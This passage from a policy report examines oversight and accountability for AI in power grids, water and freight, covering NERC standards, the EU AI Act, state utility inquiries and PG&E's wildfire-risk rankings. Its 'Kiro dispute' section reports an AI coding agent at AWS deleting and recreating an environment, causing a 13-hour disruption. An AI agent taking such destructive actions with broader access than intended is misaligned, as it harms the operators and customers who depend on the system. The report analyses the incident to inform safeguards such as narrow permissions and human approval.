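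Training rules are less specific. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires each company to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and build its controllers' training around them. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout had urged NERC to go further and have companies train controllers, computer staff and their supervisors to recognise and respond to abnormal behaviour by automation, according to FERC's *RM09-25-000 JUST for Final Rule*. Because each company writes its own list, it could remove a task that AI takes over and might then stop training people to do that task by hand.

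These rules don't cover all of North America equally. British Columbia has required certification under NERC's standard since April 2020, but Alberta's version, *Operating Personnel Credentials* from the grid operator AESO, doesn't take effect until July 2029. In the United States, the standards largely exclude local distribution, which state regulators oversee. They therefore mostly don't apply to automatic switching between feeders, one of the places where software already acts without approval.

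### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction describes a narrower group of systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring.

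Article 14 tells suppliers how to design a high-risk system. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a water company, to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

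Together the two articles cover most of what effective oversight needs, but they set no minimum time for a person to react. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the controller needed 17 minutes and had 15, and a supplier could provide everything on the list without closing that gap. A regulator could object, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to match the system's risks and autonomy, but would have to argue each case separately. The stop function should also hand control to a working fallback rather than shut down the network.

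The Act exempts critical infrastructure from three duties that apply to many other high-risk systems. Operators don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the AI. People affected by its decisions don't get the Act's right to an explanation. Suppliers register the system with a national authority instead of in the EU-wide database. One reason for these exemptions is that a public list of the AI systems running a country's grid would help attackers. Another is that a decision about a valve is rarely about a particular person. But without a public list, customers and researchers will find it hard to learn which systems operators use. Suppliers can also generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

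The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private operator that installs an AI system in 2027 might therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

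### Three test cases

**A pipe-risk ranking** that helps a water company decide which mains to replace is probably not high-risk. Although water supply is on the list and a pipe ranked too low may burst, the ranking protects the network only indirectly, through inspections and repairs that people decide on. The answer could change if the company stopped routine inspections and relied on the ranking alone, because a wrong score would then be more likely to endanger people.

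The Act treats two automatic grid switches differently even if their failure would cause the same blackout. A switch that uses a learned model to open breakers and prevent dangerous overloads is high-risk, because it performs a safety function in electricity supply. A relay that does the same job with fixed settings isn't covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

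The boundary is even less clear for neural networks that imitate an optimiser. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some systems that use machine learning to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. A supplier could argue that such a network is just a faster solver and so falls outside the definition. Excluding it would be bad for safety, because these networks can cause overloads.

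**A freight-routing tool** is usually not high-risk, because choosing a lorry for a container isn't managing road traffic, and the Act's list of infrastructure doesn't include ports or railways. (Separate EU laws govern safety equipment on railways.) But the Act also covers AI that allocates work according to people's individual behaviour or personal traits, so a program that gives the best routes to drivers with the fastest records could be high-risk as employment AI. So could software that assigns repair crews in the same way.

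### Duties that apply with or without AI

Two EU directives already cover many of the dangers AI brings to infrastructure, and both apply to energy, transport and water. One of them, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, requires medium-sized and large operators to manage risks from suppliers, keep backups and plan for continuing service after an attack. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

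The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with other hazards, such as storms and sabotage. Governments identify the operators whose services matter most, and those operators must assess their risks and prepare to restore service. Neither directive's application depends on whether the software that failed was AI. Both could therefore apply if a storm knocks out a cloud-based restoration planner, even if the planner isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

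Great Britain relies mainly on existing duties. In 2025 its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI that recommends good practice within the existing rules and doesn't create a separate AI licensing system. In the United States, the joint guidance on AI in operational technology is also non-binding. Wills summarises it for the power industry in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*.

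### New York and Connecticut

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered them to report on their use of AI twice a year. Officials called the effort one of the first of its kind in the country, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that the order covers gas, water and electric utilities. The first reports are due within 60 days, by mid-November.

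The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some utilities were already using AI and that customers might benefit. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described a possible failure or misconfiguration in critical infrastructure as "a new risk category". National Grid, which also supplies New York customers, said it would provide the inventory. The commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

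The order is a sensible start because a regulator can't supervise systems it doesn't know about. The review will cover how utilities use AI and which type they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. The type matters less than the system's authority, so the reports would be more useful if they also stated what each system can do without approval, how staff override it and when staff last worked without it.

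In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) to review utilities' use of AI, including each system's purpose and level of human oversight. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* lists the proposed scope, which includes storm response, asset management, demand forecasts, water treatment and outside vendors. The petitioners' press release makes clear that the petition concerns the utilities' use of AI, although WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* describes it as an inquiry into PURA's own use.

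Keller (2026) reported on 14 October that the petition cites statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. The petition was then a day old, and PURA had not yet decided whether to open a review.

The petitioners' evidence of harm is weaker than their case for disclosure. They claim in a press release that relying on AI weather models has weakened utilities' storm response in other states. Their main example is that recent Californian wildfires were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast, but they don't name the utility or explain how the forecast affected its response. They also say that conventional models predicted a February storm in the north-east better than AI models did, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether utilities there used the AI forecasts. That uncertainty is a good reason to make utilities report their use of AI.

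### Water and freight

Water and freight have no close equivalent to NERC's system, in which one body writes the operating rules and certifies controllers across a continent. The table compares the main arrangements in the United States.

| Network | Who certifies staff | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission grid | NERC | A controller, through a binding instruction |
| Drinking water | The state | The plant's operator, or state and federal regulators in an emergency |
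| Railways | The railway, under federal rules | The dispatcher, or the federal railway regulator in an emergency |
| Airlines | The federal aviation regulator, for flight dispatchers | The dispatcher or the captain |
| Road freight and container yards | Nobody, for planning staff | The company, or inspectors and port authorities for unsafe vehicles and ships |

Unlike NERC's rules, a common EU regulation has each electricity transmission company train and certify its own controllers. A company that wants to save staff time with AI therefore also decides whether its staff are competent to oversee the AI.

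Override rules are often more specific for water plants than for grids. Wisconsin requires a manual override for every treatment function, and Illinois requires staff to restart many processes by hand. These rules apply to a machine-learned dosing program as well as to a simple timer. But they vary between states, and federal oversight of water companies' software is weak. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

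In freight, the law mainly regulates driving. Lorry drivers need licences and have limits on their working hours, but the person who accepts or rejects an AI's delivery plan needs no qualification. Airlines have the same gap. A flight dispatcher needs a federal licence and shares responsibility with the captain for deciding whether a flight can leave safely. Crew schedulers don't need a licence, though at Southwest in 2022 they had to take over by hand when the scheduling software failed. The law didn't require the airline to have enough trained people to do this.

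### Are technology-neutral duties enough?

The argument for relying on existing duties is that customers need a working network, whatever runs it. A rule such as the N-1 requirement applies equally to a person, a conventional optimiser and a learned policy. A company can't avoid it by relabelling a product, as it perhaps can with the AI Act. Existing rules also cover the failures that have happened, since the 2003 blackout, Southwest's collapse and TenneT's frozen measurements all involved conventional software. Tong released a memorandum in February 2026 on applying existing laws to AI, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His later petition suggests he considers those laws useful but can't apply them properly without knowing what utilities are running.

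The opposing argument is that the older rules assume stable software and a person who makes the decisions. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards weren't written for AI that keeps learning or updates often. It asks who approves a model, how a utility checks its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how staff track updates. HSI is a vendor with an interest in the subject, but its questions are fair. If a utility retrains a model every week, the program may stay the same while its recommendations change. A rule that requires staff to record each new software version could miss this.

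Existing standards can change, but slowly. In 2026 FERC approved cybersecurity standards that accommodate virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual computers. Businesses had already used it widely for well over a decade. FERC was concerned that the new standards let companies excuse themselves from some requirements when a system couldn't meet them, and it told NERC to write clear criteria for this exception. A similar exception for AI could be dangerous, because a utility might claim that its model couldn't produce the records needed to investigate a failure.

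The *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, described NERC's roadmap for keeping the cybersecurity rules effective as the grid changes. The roadmap's recommendations don't bind utilities until they become standards.

Laws and standards should probably keep the same reliability duties for all software and add a few requirements where AI creates a specific difficulty. Any system that can operate equipment, learned or not, should have a tested override and a fallback. For a learned system, the operator should also have to record each retraining, repeat the safety tests before the new version takes control, and keep the previous version ready to restore. A utility that buys its AI from a supplier would need a contract that lets it do all three, because it can't test an update it doesn't know about.

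## Who is held to account after a failure?

Being held to account after a network fails can mean four things. A person or organisation may have to explain a decision to a board, a regulator or the public. They may be legally liable, and have to pay for the harm or, occasionally, face criminal charges. A regulator may penalise them for breaking the rules, as the US government penalised Southwest Airlines after its schedule collapsed. Individuals may also face professional discipline and lose a job, a certificate or a licence.

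One failure can have different consequences for different parties. The table shows the usual pattern, although the law varies between countries.

| Party | What it controls | How it usually has to account for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Whether to use the AI, and with how much authority | Explains the failure, compensates those harmed and pays penalties |
| Controller | Whether to accept a recommendation in the time available | Explains the decision and may face discipline |
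| Manager | Staffing, training, targets and priorities | Explains the decision and may lose the job, but rarely pays damages |
| Vendor | The model, its updates and its warnings | Faces claims under the contract and sometimes under product liability law |
| Regulator | The rules and the targets it approves | Explains itself to legislators, courts or an inquiry |

A duty-holder can't transfer its statutory duties to a vendor by buying software. It may recover some of its losses under the contract, but it is still accountable to its customers and regulator.

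### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a system involving automation fails, the worker nearest the event can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved conventional automation. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water. But the control room had no direct reading of the relevant water level, and a tank they used as a guide stayed full. Managers had also left a recurring filter problem unsolved. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made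 the accident worse, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In a later case that did involve AI, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers.

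### Two minutes to decide

In an invented case, an AI system warns a controller that a power line will disconnect in two minutes and cut off 10,000 customers. It recommends moving the power to a second line, which it lists with a limit of 100 megawatts. Engineers found damage on that line last week and reduced its limit to 70 megawatts, but nobody updated the AI's data. Checking the limit would take a five-minute phone call. The controller approves the plan, the second line overloads, and 40,000 customers lose power.

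The log shows a controller approving a dangerous instruction, but the decision was reasonable. Even if one such recommendation in 100 were wrong, accepting them would cut off an average of 400 customers, compared with 10,000 for refusing. Other people had more control over the outcome. A manager could have made sure that new limits reached the AI, and the vendor could have displayed the date of each limit. The duty-holder had also given the controller a decision that took longer to check than the network allowed. If the company disciplines the controller and changes nothing else, the controller becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure that others had more control over.

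The answer changes if the controller had 20 minutes and skipped a phone call the written procedure required. Elish's concept includes no threshold for how much control a person needs before blame is fair, so an investigator still has to ask what a competent colleague would have done with the same information and time. The concept applies better to discipline and public blame than to compensation, because employers generally pay for mistakes their staff make at work.

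Removing blame altogether could make people less careful. If a company promised never to discipline anyone for approving an AI's plan, a controller who approved everything unread would have an easier shift than one who checked. But blaming people for bad outcomes doesn't solve this problem, because the careless controller usually escapes blame when the AI is usually right, while the careful one in the two-minute case is blamed for bad luck. Discipline encourages care if it depends on conduct, such as skipping a required check, and if the person could have acted differently. It is therefore more useful when applied to managers, who often have months to decide.

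### PG&E's tree-clearing programme

Managers at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had that kind of time. Trees that touch the Californian utility's power lines can start wildfires. In 2019 it expanded a programme to remove hazardous trees and clear branches above its lines, and aimed eventually to cover 25,500 miles in districts with a high fire threat. PG&E could treat less than a tenth of that distance each year, so it ranked the lines by risk.

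PG&E was on probation after a jury convicted it of crimes connected with a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. The court also required an independent monitor, who later reviewed the company's wildfire prevention work. According to Courthouse News, the monitor found that PG&E had judged 100 circuits to be much riskier than 596 others, but did about 59% of its 2019 tree work on the lower-risk ones.

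According to the monitor's final report of November 2021, 18.6% of PG&E's work in 2019 was in the riskiest 10% of circuit miles, but only 6.3% was in 2020. PG&E did worse in 2020 than if crews had chosen lines at random, which would have put about 10% of the work there. The report is attached to *Prepared Testimony of Thomas Long and Sylvie Ashford* (2024).

The monitor mainly criticised PG&E for departing from its ranking. The state's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), criticised the ranking itself. Its *Audit of PG&E’s Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program in 2020* (2021) describes how staff received three rankings that disagreed. One circuit, Woodacre 1101, was second in the first list and 184th in the next.

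The second list came from a spreadsheet that averaged five scores, for wildfire, capacity, reliability, safety shutoffs and general safety, so wildfire counted for only a fifth of the total. The safety scale also appeared to be reversed, with 100 meaning the lowest risk on that scale and the highest on the other four.

In an invented example, circuit A scores 80 on four measures and has the most dangerous possible safety rating, while circuit B scores 70 on the same four and has the safest possible rating. If every scale runs in the correct direction, A averages 84 and B averages 56. If the safety scale is inverted, A averages 64 and B averages 76, so crews would go to B first.

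The model had errors, and management also departed from it. Even if crews had followed the rankings exactly, the averaged list would probably have sent some of them to the wrong lines. In practice, they followed none of the lists. Whichever ranking the CPUC used, the 20 riskiest circuits received less than 5% of the 1,878 miles of work in 2020. PG&E told the auditors that it had given each region a mileage target and a set of circuits to work on. A mileage target gives managers a reason to choose the easy miles.

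PG&E later gave three reasons for the failure, which the regulator lists in CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022):

- Crews spent part of 2020 finishing work left over from 2019.
- The averaged ranking did not focus only on wildfire.
- The company's goal was to do 50% of the work on the riskiest 50% of circuits.

The averaging was a fault in the model, but management was responsible for the leftover work and the goal. The goal was weak, because crews choosing circuits at random would roughly have met it.

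The regulator doesn't identify AI in the rankings used for 2020, so this case is evidence about AI only by analogy. Even a much better model would have made little difference if managers had still sent crews elsewhere.

### What the regulator did

In April 2021, CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021) placed PG&E in the first of six steps of enhanced oversight, the last of which can end with the company losing its right to operate as an electric utility. The first step involved no fine, but PG&E had to answer for its decisions by explaining what had gone wrong and reporting every 90 days. A senior officer had to verify that PG&E was using the ranking it reported and that staff knew where to work.

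PG&E did 96% of its 2021 tree work in the riskiest 10% of line sections, and the CPUC ended the special oversight in December 2022. The CPUC had written in November 2021 that the first step had achieved its "intended effect". But the monitor dates the turning point to autumn 2020, when a new chief risk officer set up a committee to review projects by risk. That was months before the CPUC's order, though at about the time the monitor complained to the court. Outside pressure probably helped, but the order can't explain all of the improvement.

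The improvement also measures only where crews worked and doesn't show how many fires they prevented. CPUC staff found that PG&E had not compared its model's risk estimates before and after the 2021 work.

The regulator also contributed to the earlier failure. It approved lowering the annual target from about 2,450 miles to 1,800, and PG&E could meet that target by clearing low-risk lines. According to the monitor's report in Long and Ashford, PG&E largely met its approved targets while its equipment continued to cause wildfires.

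It is harder to say which managers should answer for the programme, because the company had five chief executives and four heads of electric operations in four and a half years. Staff lower down were easier to identify, but blaming them could be unfair. In one case, the monitor's team found a tree singed by a power line. An inspector had twice marked it for work within 30 days, but didn't have access to the database that generated the work orders. As with the oil sample at North Hyde, someone had recorded the danger and the organisation had not acted on it.

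### The Kiro dispute

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a disruption in December 2025 that involved its AI coding agent, Kiro. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro change a system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

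Amazon attributed the disruption to user error, not AI. It said a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) caused the problem, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to analyse their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

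The two versions are more compatible than the dispute makes them seem. Amazon's version implies that an agent should have its own account with narrow permissions, not the rights of the engineer who uses it. The newspaper's implies that a person should approve each destructive action. An operator needs both protections, because permissions limit the damage an agent can do and approval gives someone a chance to stop it. Amazon fairly points out that a person could have made the same change, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to.

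Amazon went beyond correcting the role and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which adds a second person. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The description is reasonable if the engineer set the permissions, but if somebody else did and the engineer didn't know, the engineer could be in a moral crumple zone. Outsiders can't tell who set them because AWS has not published its internal report. The OECD incident database entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, but its text is AI-generated and doesn't explain how this fits with the permissions Kiro had.

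The AI system in this case acted on cloud infrastructure rather than pumps or breakers, but the analogy is close because a utility could also let an agent work through a controller's login. The log would then show the controller's name beside every command the agent sent.

### The records an investigator needs

An investigator has to reconstruct what the AI did and what the controller could have known. The table lists the main records and what the investigator could learn from each in the two-minute case.

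| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The AI used the old limit of 100 megawatts |
| Model version | The vendor had changed the software since the last test |
| Recommendation | The plan expressed high confidence and gave no warning about old data |
| Alternatives shown | The screen offered no safer plan, such as disconnecting a few customers |
| Time available | The controller had two minutes for a check that takes five |
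| Human action | The controller opened the line's data page before approving |
| Reason for override | Colleagues had rejected earlier plans because they doubted the limits |

The last record comes from other shifts, since this controller accepted the plan. It might show that managers had received a warning. Controllers shouldn't have to type an explanation during an emergency, so the system could record a few spoken words and let them add detail afterwards. The operator should also log any agent's permissions and keep copies where neither the agent nor a system reset can erase them.

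PG&E's case shows how difficult an investigation can be without such records. According to the audit, CPUC staff asked for the tree-work ranking in July 2020 and received one in late September, after a second request. In November, PG&E said this ranking did not reflect its 2020 plans. In January, it said the list was the only wildfire model it had used for 2019 and 2020, with extra scores added. It later admitted it had answered the regulator's questions too narrowly. A log of which version staff used, and when, would have settled the matter quickly.

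### Who can see the records?

Regulated utilities usually need permission to recover their costs from customers. The proceedings to decide these requests can make company records public, because other parties may question the spending. When PG&E asked to charge customers for wildfire work, The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, challenged the request. The attachments to the testimony by Long and Ashford include dozens of PG&E's answers to the group's questions and the monitor's report.

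But cost recovery can discourage record-keeping. A note that a manager ignored a risk ranking might later cost the company millions, so staff may prefer not to write it. A regulator can change this incentive by requiring the records in advance and denying cost recovery when they are missing.

Vendor contracts determine whether the utility has the records. If the AI runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may hold the inputs and old model versions and delete them after a few weeks. The contract should specify how long the vendor keeps these records, who can see them and how quickly the vendor must hand them over after an incident.

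Contracts also often cap the vendor's liability. Suppose a utility pays £200,000 a year for an AI system, the contract caps damages at one year's fee, and a bad recommendation causes £10 million of losses. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, the utility bears £9.8 million of the losses, and the vendor has little financial reason to prevent the next failure. The regulator may then have to decide how much of the utility's share can be passed on to its customers.

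Trade secrecy is a more legitimate obstacle, because a competitor could copy a model from its code or training data. But an investigator may not need either. In the two-minute case, the vendor could run the same version on the recorded inputs while the investigator watched, then run it again with the line's limit changed from 100 megawatts to 70. If the recommendation changed, the outdated limit was probably the cause. The vendor could show more sensitive material to the regulator in confidence. None of this works if the vendor has deleted the old version. Some models also give different answers each time they run, so a record of the original recommendation is essential.

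### No-blame reporting and enforcement

Records of a failure don't show how often staff narrowly avoided one. No-blame reporting is meant to collect these near misses by protecting people who describe their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

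Enforcement is better at changing the behaviour of an organisation that doesn't want to admit a problem. PG&E did not report its failure to follow the risk rankings, and the CPUC says its staff discovered it through "persistent inquiry". The monitor also found that some PG&E workers, especially the longest-serving, still expected the company to retaliate against people who brought bad news. A reporting scheme run by their own managers would probably have received few reports.

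Penalties and confidential reporting can undermine each other. If a regulator uses one confidential report to punish the person who wrote it, others will stop reporting. If a company can avoid penalties just by reporting each failure, it has less reason to prevent the next one.

The two can coexist if a separate body receives the reports and the protection covers individuals, not the company. In the two-minute case, the controller could tell this body that staff regularly approve plans they have no time to check. The body would warn the company and the regulator without naming the controller. The regulator could still demand the system's logs, and could penalise the company for knowing about the problem and doing nothing. Controllers would lose their protection if they falsified records or deliberately ignored a required check, and the rules should define these exceptions in advance.
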